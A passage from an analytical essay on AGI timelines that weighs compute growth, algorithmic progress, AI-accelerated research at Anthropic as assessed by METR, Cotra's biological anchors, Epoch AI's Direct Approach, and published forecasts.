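The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans, which the press reported in September 2025. Under those plans, compute keeps growing at about its old rate until 2028 and then grows more slowly. An AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because developers must make more of the progress toward them after compute growth slows. The delays would be longer still if the curve flattens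 at the top, and there are hints of this in the uncorrected data. Allowing for that flattening increases the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

Recent history doesn't fit the proportional rule perfectly. Epoch AI found that its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Training compute grew at about the same rate throughout. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, so a new method seems to have raised the pace. Another new method could do the same in the 2030s, though nobody can predict when.

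### How long before research slows?

The equations describe where the pace of research ends up, but not how quickly it gets there. Whitfill and colleagues think research adjusts to the growth of compute within months. The reply to *Slowdown After 2028* that predicts no obvious slowdown until 2031 or 2032 implies a much longer delay. Its author guesses, with low confidence, that if AI companies stopped adding both compute and staff today, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Companies that are no longer busy expanding could learn to make better use of the people and chips they already have.

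The ideas equation can reproduce either view, depending on the value of λ. In the table below, compute growth falls to a quarter of its present rate. The quick version assumes that research closes half of any gap in six months at today's compute growth. The slow version matches the reply's guess that progress would take two and a half years to halve if inputs stopped growing.

| Years after the slowdown | Pace of algorithmic progress, quick adjustment | Slow adjustment |
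|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% of the old pace | 78% |
| 2 | 40% | 65% |
| 3 | 34% | 56% |
| 5 | 29% | 46% |
| In the long run | 25% | 25% |

Even in the quick version, algorithmic progress takes about a year to slow to half its pace, because slower compute growth also slows the adjustment. A forecaster who expects compute to slow at the end of 2030 should therefore keep some of the extra probability for the early 2030s, and quite a lot of it if the reply is right.

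### If AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute limits research, so software progress on existing chips can't speed up in their model. An appendix relaxes this assumption by giving labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and compute one-third. Halving the growth of compute then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The result barely changes because OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6-fold a year, so labour contributes little growth in either case.

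AI labour could grow much faster than that. With the same weights, and research compute now growing fourfold a year, a developer whose compute growth fell to twofold could keep its old pace of algorithmic progress if its research labour grew about sevenfold a year. If compute growth fell to 1.4-fold, labour would have to grow about 14-fold. No company can hire that fast, but with AI it might conceivably reach such rates for a while.

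The best evidence that AI is already speeding up algorithmic progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figures. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

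*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

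Anthropic's own statements also suggest that AI is speeding up progress. Its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company reaches when it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic told investors in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the observed acceleration is already enough to meet it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models Anthropic had in July may already have crossed its early warning threshold.

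Some well-informed people did not expect this. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year. Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to argue that there was only one jump, with the model called Mythos, and no lasting change in pace, although its public models alone could still support that view. Todd extrapolates Anthropic's internal figures on automation and finds that Claude models would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

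### How much help would that take?

Cotra uses METR's estimate to infer how much AI must be helping researchers. Effective compute grows twelvefold a year on Todd's figures, so doubling the pace means 144-fold growth. If training compute still supplies fourfold, algorithms have to supply 36-fold instead of threefold, which is 3.3 times the old pace measured in orders of magnitude. Cotra uses a speedup of two to three times. She assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so the boost to labour has to be the square of that speedup, or roughly four- to ninefold. She settles on about tenfold because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold from internal models.

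The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since Cotra's estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Her reasoning is also a problem for optimists about the 2030s, because it implies that a one-off tenfold boost to labour speeds up research only for a time. As ideas get harder to find, AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

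Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. He uses Greenblatt's model, in which research output depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. If both inputs grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the joint gain. Applying that fraction to METR's 80% leaves AI with 44%. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but that does not show how much of the acceleration came from extra experiments.

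The "this decade or bust" argument depends more on this dispute than on the size of the speed-up. If nearly half of the acceleration needs extra chips in the laboratory, it will weaken when chips become scarce. METR's measurements cover only a period when compute was growing fast, so they can't show how well AI would sustain research once that growth slows. Regular figures on how companies divide their compute would help, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first snapshot.

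It is also unclear how far the acceleration extends. METR measured well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI warns that progress in 2024 may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. An AI that could do essentially all cognitive work would have to handle many such tasks.

### Would the feedback sustain itself?

Suppose AI does all the research. Each time algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With the weights Whitfill and colleagues use in their appendix, doubling the research workforce eventually improves algorithms by 0.64 of a doubling (0.95 × 0.67). That enlarges the workforce again and brings another 0.41 of a doubling, then 0.26, and so on. Because each round is smaller than the last, the feedback fades after multiplying any initial improvement by about 2.8. If the 0.64 were above 1, each round would be larger than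 the last, and progress would keep accelerating without any new chips.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and usually an optimist, thinks the feedback is much weaker than the calculation above suggests. He estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that it would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, compared with only 1.6 times in that calculation. Naam argues that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down. He also wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment six weeks later weakens that last point but not the others, because feedback too weak to sustain itself would still be expected to cause a temporary speed-up.

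In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that AI progress can become infinitely fast at a finite date only if the time needed to build each new generation of AI shrinks rapidly towards zero. If one generation takes six months to build, the next three, the next six weeks and so on, infinitely many generations fit into a year. If each generation doubles the speed of progress while still taking three months, growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Large training runs now last for months, and developers have good reasons to keep them long, so build times are unlikely to shrink that far soon. Ord also doubts that coding is what holds research back. Researchers have to choose which experiments to run and think of new architectures, and he sees little sign that AI can do this yet.

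Both writers argue against an explosion, but even without one, algorithmic progress in the early 2030s could be nearly as fast as it is today. Suppose that training compute, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers all grow 1.5-fold a year. With the weights used above, fully automated research would then improve algorithms about 2.9-fold a year, close to the present rate. If feedback is as weak as Naam thinks (and his figure refers to the same quantity), the rate would be at most about 1.6-fold.

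The result is very sensitive to the calculation's inputs. Raising the ratio λ/β from 0.95 to 1.5 turns fading feedback into runaway feedback, and 0.95 is a rough estimate for a single company. The calculation also treats better AI only as more researchers, though smarter AI might make discoveries that no number of today's models could. On the other hand, if some part of the work still needs humans, that part will limit how fast the effective workforce can grow.

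### What this does to the forecast

The forecaster from the earlier example, who spreads probability evenly over the next 12 OOMs, can now try different assumptions about research. Compute grows fourfold a year until the end of 2030 and 1.5-fold a year afterwards, while algorithms improve threefold a year at first.

| What happens to research | Probability in 2027–2030 | Yearly rate at the end of 2030 | Probability in 2031 | Probability in 2031–2035 |
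|---|---|---|---|---|
| It slows as soon as compute does | 36% | 9.0% | 2.6% | 13% |
| It slows with the reply's longer delay | 36% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 20% |
| AI takes it over completely in 2031 | 36% | 9.0% | 5.3% | 27% |
| AI speeds up all progress 1.4-fold until then, and takes research over in 2031 | 50% | 12.6% | 5.3% | 27% |

In the top row, the yearly probability falls by more than two-thirds at the end of the decade, as Aschenbrenner and Patel describe. A delay leaves this decade's share unchanged but moves probability from the distant future into the early 2030s. In the row where AI takes over research in 2031, the yearly probability after 2030 is more than half what it was before. The hazard rate in that row falls from about 12% in 2030 to 8% in 2031 and is back at 12% by 2035, partly because an even spread with a fixed upper end always makes each remaining OOM more likely to produce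 AGI as earlier ones pass without it.

The bottom row applies the more cautious of METR's estimates to the whole field for four years, which goes well beyond the evidence from one company. It gives this decade much more probability, with a steeper fall afterwards than in the row above, because AIs doing research need chips too. Early automation therefore strengthens the case for this decade but leaves much of the drop in place, while automation that arrives just as compute growth slows mostly removes the drop. If the feedback is as weak as Naam believes, automating research adds little, and the probabilities after 2030 look much like those in the top two rows.

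The bottom two rows make sense only if AGI means AI that can do essentially all cognitive work. Aschenbrenner counts an automated AI researcher as AGI. By that definition, AGI has already arrived once AI takes over research completely, so only the partial help AI gives before then can make AGI arrive sooner.

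## How much compute might AGI need, and is compute the right measure?

A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the next 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute needs a basis for choosing 12. Researchers have based estimates of the compute AGI might need on the brain, on the point at which a model's writing would pass for an expert's, and on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. These methods all assume that compute measures the distance to AGI, which some prominent researchers doubt.

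### Counting the brain's operations

The earliest estimates, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg (later a co-founder of DeepMind), were of how many operations a brain performs each second. All three predicted AGI for about the time when computers would match that speed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) credits them with a surprisingly good record. Kurzweil and Legg, writing in about 2000, both expected AGI in the late 2020s. But Moravec predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Since the method gave Moravec two dates thirty years apart, it deserves only modest credit when one of its forecasts looks right.

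These forecasters compared computers with a brain that had already learned what it knows, but modern AI needs far more compute to learn than to run. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 blog review, training GPT-3 on the sort of machine that runs it would take tens or hundreds of years. The review also cites researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that a brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. A Japanese supercomputer had already reached 10¹⁷, so speed alone was not enough to produce AGI.

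### Cotra's anchors

Cotra's 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines* estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with that year's algorithms. It uses six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. When she posted the draft, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

Three of them concern an artificial neural network that computes about as much per second as a brain. The central estimate for a brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second, which Cotra raised to 10¹⁶ because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. At about ten operations per parameter, such a network has 10¹⁵ parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3. Measured relationships between a model's size and the data it needs then give a training requirement of roughly 10³⁰ operations, multiplied by a factor for the "horizon", the time it takes to find out whether a change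 has improved the model. A darts player sees the result of a throw within a second, while a forester who plants the wrong trees may not know for decades. Cotra did not know which horizon AGI needs, so she used short, medium and long ones.

The medians and weights below come from Epoch AI's 2022 summary of her report.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
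| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
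| None of these | More compute than the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

*Biological Anchors* reports slightly different weights, with 20% on the short horizon and 15% on the long one. It also shows how rough the evolution figure is. It estimates that animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, with about 10²⁰ alive at any moment, each performing 10⁵ operations per second. The last number is for a nematode worm, and the report applies it to every animal because worms far outnumber the others.

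Before any adjustment, the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, starting at about 10²⁴ operations for a human childhood. Cotra raised this lifetime anchor to 10²⁸, partly because nature is hard to match and partly because the lower figure implied that someone should probably have built transformative AI already. Since no one had, she also removed probability from levels of compute that developers had reached by 2020.

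She then estimated when someone could afford the compute. She expected algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years and the price of compute to halve every two and a half years. She expected spending on a single training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The median was not very sensitive to the weights. When *Biological Anchors* changed them along with several economic assumptions, the median moved only to about 2065.

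### What Cotra got wrong

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it has grown 10.7-fold a year. She expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%, which explains roughly three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. She also did not account for training runs getting longer.

Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used. She assumed slower progress towards AGI, because researchers can improve faster on a simple task with a clear score. Later work suggested the opposite, because researchers had already found most of the improvements on that easy task, while harder tasks still left plenty of room. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

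GPT-3 is about 11 orders of magnitude below the median of her medium-horizon anchor. Developers would need 20 years to close that gap at the pace she expected, and longer once spending slowed, but fewer than 11 years at the actual pace. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's later version of the model, its date for AGI similarly moved from 2043 to 2030.

The researcher Marius Hobbhahn identified a more general problem with Cotra's forecast. She spread the compute requirement over an enormous range but used a single value for inputs such as algorithmic progress, so the forecast was overconfident even though it looked very uncertain. It gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as many forecasters now expect.

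Cotra's anchors give a very different answer with today's growth rates. Suppose the largest training run so far used 4 × 10²⁷ operations, and algorithms have become about a thousand times as efficient since 2020. That run is then equivalent to 4 × 10³⁰ operations with 2020 algorithms, which is how Cotra's anchors are measured. Four more years of twelvefold annual growth would bring the total to about 8 × 10³⁴, just past the medium-horizon median. If each anchor is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 OOMs (an assumption made for this example), 42% of the remaining probability falls in 2027–2030, or 30% if the largest run of 2030 uses only 10²⁹ operations, as Epoch AI expects. The same requirement that once supported a median of 2050 now gives this decade about a third of the probability.

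### Barnett's chart

*A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) reprints Aschenbrenner's addendum in full. The addendum recommends a chart by Barnett that considers "just compute and biological bounds". The chart is meant to show how much of the gap between low and high biological estimates developers cross in each decade.

Cotra's unadjusted estimates of 10²⁴ operations for a childhood and 10⁴¹ for evolution can serve as the bounds. They are 17 orders of magnitude (OOMs) apart. If the largest training run grows from about 10²³ operations in 2020 to 10²⁹ in 2030, developers cross five of these OOMs in one decade. If growth then slowed to 1.5-fold a year, they would cross fewer than two in the next decade. Better algorithms would increase the number crossed in both decades.

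The picture supports Aschenbrenner's point about the 2020s as a whole, but most of that progress has already happened. If the largest run has reached 4 × 10²⁷ operations, only 1.4 OOMs of physical compute are left before 10²⁹, out of the 13.4 between that run and the evolution bound. Spreading the remaining probability evenly across those 13.4 OOMs would put about 10% of it on the next 1.4. A reader who sees a steep line through the 2020s could easily mistake progress made in the decade's first seven years for progress still to come.

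Charts like this also depend heavily on the growth forecast. An earlier essay from AI Impacts compared the compute trend at the time with a human childhood, the games that the Go program AlphaGo Zero played to become superhuman, and evolution. It projected that the largest experiment would use about 10²⁷ operations if the trend lasted 3.5 more years, and about 4 × 10³³ if it lasted 10. The upper figure is some 40,000 times what Epoch AI now expects for 2030. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* compares future runs with upper bounds for matching the brain. Its range is similarly wide, from 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ operations for budgets of $1 billion to $100 billion.

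### When a model's writing passes for an expert's

Epoch AI's Direct Approach does without the brain. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who developed it, start from the fact that a language model's average error in predicting text falls in a regular way as developers enlarge the model and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The gap between L and E is the average evidence per token that an ideal judge gets when trying to tell the model's writing from a human's. As the gap shrinks, the judge has to read more. If the judge still can't tell after reading a whole scientific paper, the model can presumably do the work that goes into such a paper.

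Human judges are worse than ideal ones, so the method multiplies the reading they need by a slowdown factor S. A judge who wants odds of ten to one then has to read

k = S · ln 10 / (L − E)

tokens. Epoch AI's central values are roughly 21,000 for k and 53 for S, both from polls of its own staff. The gap must then be about 0.006. With Epoch AI's values for the other constants, and six operations per parameter per token, the cheapest way to get there takes about 10³⁴ operations.

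It also takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens, thousands of times as many as Common Crawl held before 2023. The calculation therefore assumes that suitable text is unlimited or that developers find a substitute.

The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. With α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, a tenfold increase in k raises the compute requirement by 1/0.34 + 1/0.28, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's 80% interval for k runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and that range alone spreads the estimate over 13 orders of magnitude. The result is almost as vague as estimates based on questions about worms, although the question behind it is more relevant.

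Epoch AI calls the result a soft upper bound, because there may be ways to automate good reasoning that take less compute than imitating human text almost perfectly. To allow for this, it moves every estimate closer to 10²⁵ operations, so that five-sevenths of the original distance in OOMs remains. The scaling law doesn't determine that fraction. A requirement of 10³⁴ becomes about 10³¹·⁴, a reduction of 2.6 OOMs, or more than two years of growth at the present pace.

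The method rules out past levels of compute gradually. Each year developers spent at a given level counts as a failed attempt, and counts most against requirements near or below it. The update uses eight years at 10¹⁷ operations, two at 10²³ and one at 10²⁵. A requirement of 10²³ then keeps only about 0.2% of its original weight, one of 10²⁵ keeps 22%, and one of 10²⁸ keeps 82%. This is more reasonable than a sharp cut-off because a company may have enough compute for a year or two before it learns how to use it. With its 2023 settings, this version of the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030.

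### Reading the requirement off task lengths

The AI Futures Project thinks AI's performance is now better evidence than comparisons with the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extrapolates METR's time horizons for coding tasks. The team guesses how long a task an AI must handle to replace an AI company's whole coding staff, which would make it an Automated Coder, then estimates the effective compute needed to reach that length. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team estimated that AI could seriously start to improve itself once it can handle tasks between a few weeks and a few months long.

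Whitfill and colleagues found that ten times the compute makes a model's time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If today's best models have a time horizon of two working days, ten times the compute would, at that rate, extend it to about 5.6 working days.

| Task length required | Further OOMs of effective compute | Years at twelvefold growth |
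|---|---|---|
| Three weeks of work | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Three months | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| One year | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Ten years | 6.9 | 6.4 |

If the required task length could be anywhere from three weeks to ten years, the compute estimate spans only 5 OOMs, compared with 17 for the biological bounds. A tenfold error in task length shifts the compute estimate by 2.2 OOMs, a third as much as a tenfold error in k does in the Direct Approach. The method also needs no separate step to exclude past levels of compute, because it starts from what today's models can do.

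The requirement could be lower than the table suggests. The AI Futures Project expects AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. Steady exponential growth in the time horizon would never reach that point, so the project assumes by default that each doubling is easier than the last.

But the uncertainty about AGI, in the sense of essentially all cognitive work, is wider than the narrow range in the table. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear goals, and the method assumes that an AI able to do long tasks of this kind can do a company's messier work too. Coding is also only the first milestone. The model adds the ability to choose good research directions as a later stage, and its authors describe their translation from research skills to general ability as very rough.

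### What the width does

The next table shows why width matters. Each entry is the probability that AGI arrives in 2027–2030. The table uses the same path as the calculation with Cotra's anchors, from 4 × 10³⁰ to about 8 × 10³⁴ operations by the end of 2030, and leaves out requirements below the starting point.

| Centre of the requirement | Standard deviation of 1 OOM | 3 OOMs | 5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
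| 10³² | Almost 100% | 75% | 54% |
| 3 × 10³⁴ | 66% | 51% | 40% |
| 10³⁷ | 2% | 23% | 26% |

Forecasters who trust their estimate of the compute AGI needs to within an order of magnitude (OOM) can give AGI this decade almost any probability, depending on their central estimate. With a standard deviation of 5 OOMs, the same spread of central estimates gives probabilities from only 26% to 54%. Such uncertainty therefore rules out great confidence that AGI will arrive by 2030. It does not make AGI this decade improbable, contrary to what critics of short timelines sometimes suppose. Both conclusions assume that compute is the right measure and that its fast growth lasts four more years.

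### What is an OOM of effective compute?

Effective compute lacks the clear unit that physical compute has. Aschenbrenner admits that "unhobbling" is hard to fit on the scale, and the examples in Situational Awareness show why. When OpenAI trained a small model on human feedback, raters liked its answers as much as those of a model more than a hundred times its size without that training. On maths problems, letting a model reason step by step helped as much as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute. An Epoch AI survey put the gain from tools and similar additions at 5- to 30-fold on many benchmarks.

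These numbers don't combine into one total. A hundredfold gain in how much people like the answers doesn't make a model a hundred times better at proofs. Even for ordinary algorithmic progress, estimates of the rate differ by up to an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. So "five OOMs in four years" can mean quite different amounts of progress, depending on the test.

A model can also make up for less training by using more compute when it runs. In the board game Hex, a program with 1.2 OOMs more compute during play did as well as one with 1 OOM more training compute. Aschenbrenner speculates that if language models followed a similar rule, 4 OOMs of extra thinking would be worth about 3 OOMs of training. But a developer pays for training once, while the extra thinking has to be paid for on every use. Koene also considers the cost of the whole scale-up. If clusters costing between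 $100 billion and $1 trillion don't produce AGI, he expects hiring human researchers to be cheaper than scaling further.

The best defence of the scale came from a reader of the *Draft report on AI timelines*, who argued that Cotra's framework doesn't assume compute is the bottleneck. Someone who thinks the real problem is data or ideas can say that AGI would need an astronomical amount of compute with those available in 2020, and then lower the requirement each year as they improve.

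Treating progress as a fall in the compute AGI requires keeps the framework general but makes it much less useful for the "this decade or bust" argument. That argument relies on budgets and chips because people can measure their growth and estimate its limits. If progress towards AGI comes mainly from a falling compute requirement, those measurements are of little help in judging how fast developers are approaching AGI or when they will slow down.

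### Do ideas arrive with compute?

In late 2025 two of OpenAI's co-founders argued in interviews with Patel that scale would not be enough. Andrej Karpathy thought AGI was about a decade away, because AI agents still lacked several abilities, including continual learning. Patel had made the same point about continual learning that June. Ilya Sutskever said the field was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research, though now with big computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI, because models generalise far worse than people.

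Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, had made a related objection to Cotra's report. He expected a new paradigm to invalidate calculations based on the methods of 2020, much as nobody could have built an aeroplane in 1900 by spending more. He thought this made AGI likely to come sooner than she predicted, because researchers would not wait until the 2050s for existing methods to succeed. Astral Codex Ten finds that he was right to expect AGI sooner, but that the paradigm has not yet changed. It counts the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 as a change of pace within the same paradigm.

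That judgement gives compute somewhat too much credit, because training compute grew no faster at the time and a new idea achieved what extra chips had not. Whether more compute helped researchers find that idea matters more than whether it counts as a "paradigm".

History gives some reason to think that progress in AI methods has depended on more compute. Epoch AI notes that researchers proposed many of the methods behind modern AI decades before they worked well, and that these methods became competitive only when much more compute was available. A good idea may look bad when tried on too small a model. Reasoning training fits this pattern too, because it rewards successes and so needs a base model that can already solve some problems.

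Progress on predicted obstacles supports the same conclusion. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner listed abilities that models still lacked: remembering things long-term, using a computer, thinking before answering, working on projects for days, and knowing a particular user or company. Developers have since made great progress on most of these. Models reason at length, operate computers and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with proofs that computers could check.

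The mathematical results are hard to reconcile with the claim that current methods can only recombine known solutions, because these problems had no known solutions. They are weaker evidence against what Sutskever said about generalisation. Mathematicians had already stated the problems precisely, and a computer can check a proof step by step, so a system can try a huge number of approaches and discard the failures. A manager deciding which product to develop, or a historian weighing unreliable witnesses, has no such check. The need for new ideas remains a serious objection for that kind of work, and AGI has to do a lot of it.

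### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Developers teach models to reason mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces what it did when it succeeded. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov suspected that this mostly draws out abilities the model already has. If so, the model's abilities before this training limit how much the method can improve it.

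His main evidence came from experiments that gave models many attempts at each problem. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves 70% of the problems every time and never solves the rest. The trained model leads by 70% to 5% on the first attempt, but after 24 attempts the base model has solved about 71%. In the real experiments, the base models overtook the trained ones after between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. Longer training did not delay the crossing point and sometimes made it earlier. Nesov also cited a paper in which only a thousand worked examples brought an ordinary model up to a similar level.

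He qualified this claim because the longest training run in the experiments lasted only 450 steps. He thought much more compute might produce new abilities, as it had for AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. He expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028.

Evidence since then has weakened the strong version of the objection, that training only makes reliable what a base model could already do within a few hundred attempts. If that were true, AI should have struggled with problems that no mathematician had solved, but it has solved some of them. These results don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the systems may also have used stronger base models, long searches and many agents working together. A narrower objection also survives, which is that reinforcement learning depends on checkable answers, so success in mathematics doesn't show that it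 creates abilities where nobody can score the attempts.

### Learning on the job

Of all the obstacles that critics named in 2025, continual learning is the one that the new evidence undermines least. A system can prove a theorem or finish a day's programming without remembering anything afterwards, but an employee who forgot everything each evening would be useless in many jobs, however brilliant. Time horizons hardly test continual learning, since a model starts every task in the benchmark with no memory of the others.

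Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, dismisses most claims about the limits of current methods because he thinks developers have spent ten years disproving them. He takes such claims more seriously for continual learning and for data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. In late 2025, he thought human-level performance on either might be only a few years away, but also that developers might have made only a small fraction of the progress needed.

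Both abilities complicate using compute as a scale. People become competent after a childhood that Cotra's method estimates at about 10²⁴ operations, less than OpenAI used for GPT-4. Forecasters exclude that level because developers passed it years ago without producing AGI, but this shows only that it isn't enough with the methods they have tried. If someone discovers how to make AI learn as efficiently as a person, the requirement could fall by many orders of magnitude, to a level that dozens of companies can already afford. The date of AGI would then depend on when someone made that discovery, and researchers could keep looking for it after the growth in compute had slowed, using the machines built during the boom.

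## What shapes do published forecasts take, and how have they scored?

In most published forecasts, the yearly odds of advanced AI are highest in the next few years, with a long tail of much later dates. This resembles the shape that "this decade or bust" implies, though some forecasters who share the early peak expect no drop in the odds when the decade ends. Over the past two years, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

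### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project gives the most detailed dates. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each forecast when an Automated Coder, which could replace an AI company's whole coding staff, will arrive. In *Broad Timelines*, written for Forethought in March 2026, Toby Ord forecasts transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

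The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* combines the forecasts of about 1,900 people on a public website. Where a forecaster gave no figure for the end of 2030, the last column shows what the other dates imply.

| Forecaster | Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% | By the end of 2030 |
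|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | Over 90% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | Over 60% |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | Over 50% |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | First general AI system | – | April 2030 | – | Over 50% |
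| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2029 | 2038 | 2126 | About 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI that most panellists recognise | – | About 2057 | After 2100 | Well below 20% |

The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, the experts put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, which puts the overall median at about 2057. That date is approximate because different people's medians don't strictly combine like this. The panel's superforecasters gave 2047 instead of 2050 as the 50% date if AGI arrives before 2100.

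The three Automated Coder forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without regulation, agreements to slow down or other deliberate delays. Anyone who expects such delays has to lower the numbers. For example, a 20% chance of a pause lasting beyond 2030 would turn a 55% forecast into 44%.

The group's favourite method extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In August Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2. He expected the part above 1 to double every five months and guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Starting from 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, the date would be May 2029. Starting from 4, the uplift Anthropic's staff reported, it would be September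 2027.

Two other methods, which extrapolate time horizons and company revenue, gave Kokotajlo similar dates, and he took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. It is not a strong reason, because he guessed the inputs to all three methods, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that fitted their existing views.

These forecasters have since revised their dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's report on Anthropic, that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, Kokotajlo had forecast a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The forecasters all now think that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work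 will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no major deliberate slowdown.

Others have moved in the same direction, though not as far. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, but Mowshowitz would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He also reports that Patel, whose timeline was slightly beyond 2032 last year, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

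### How much do the milestones explain?

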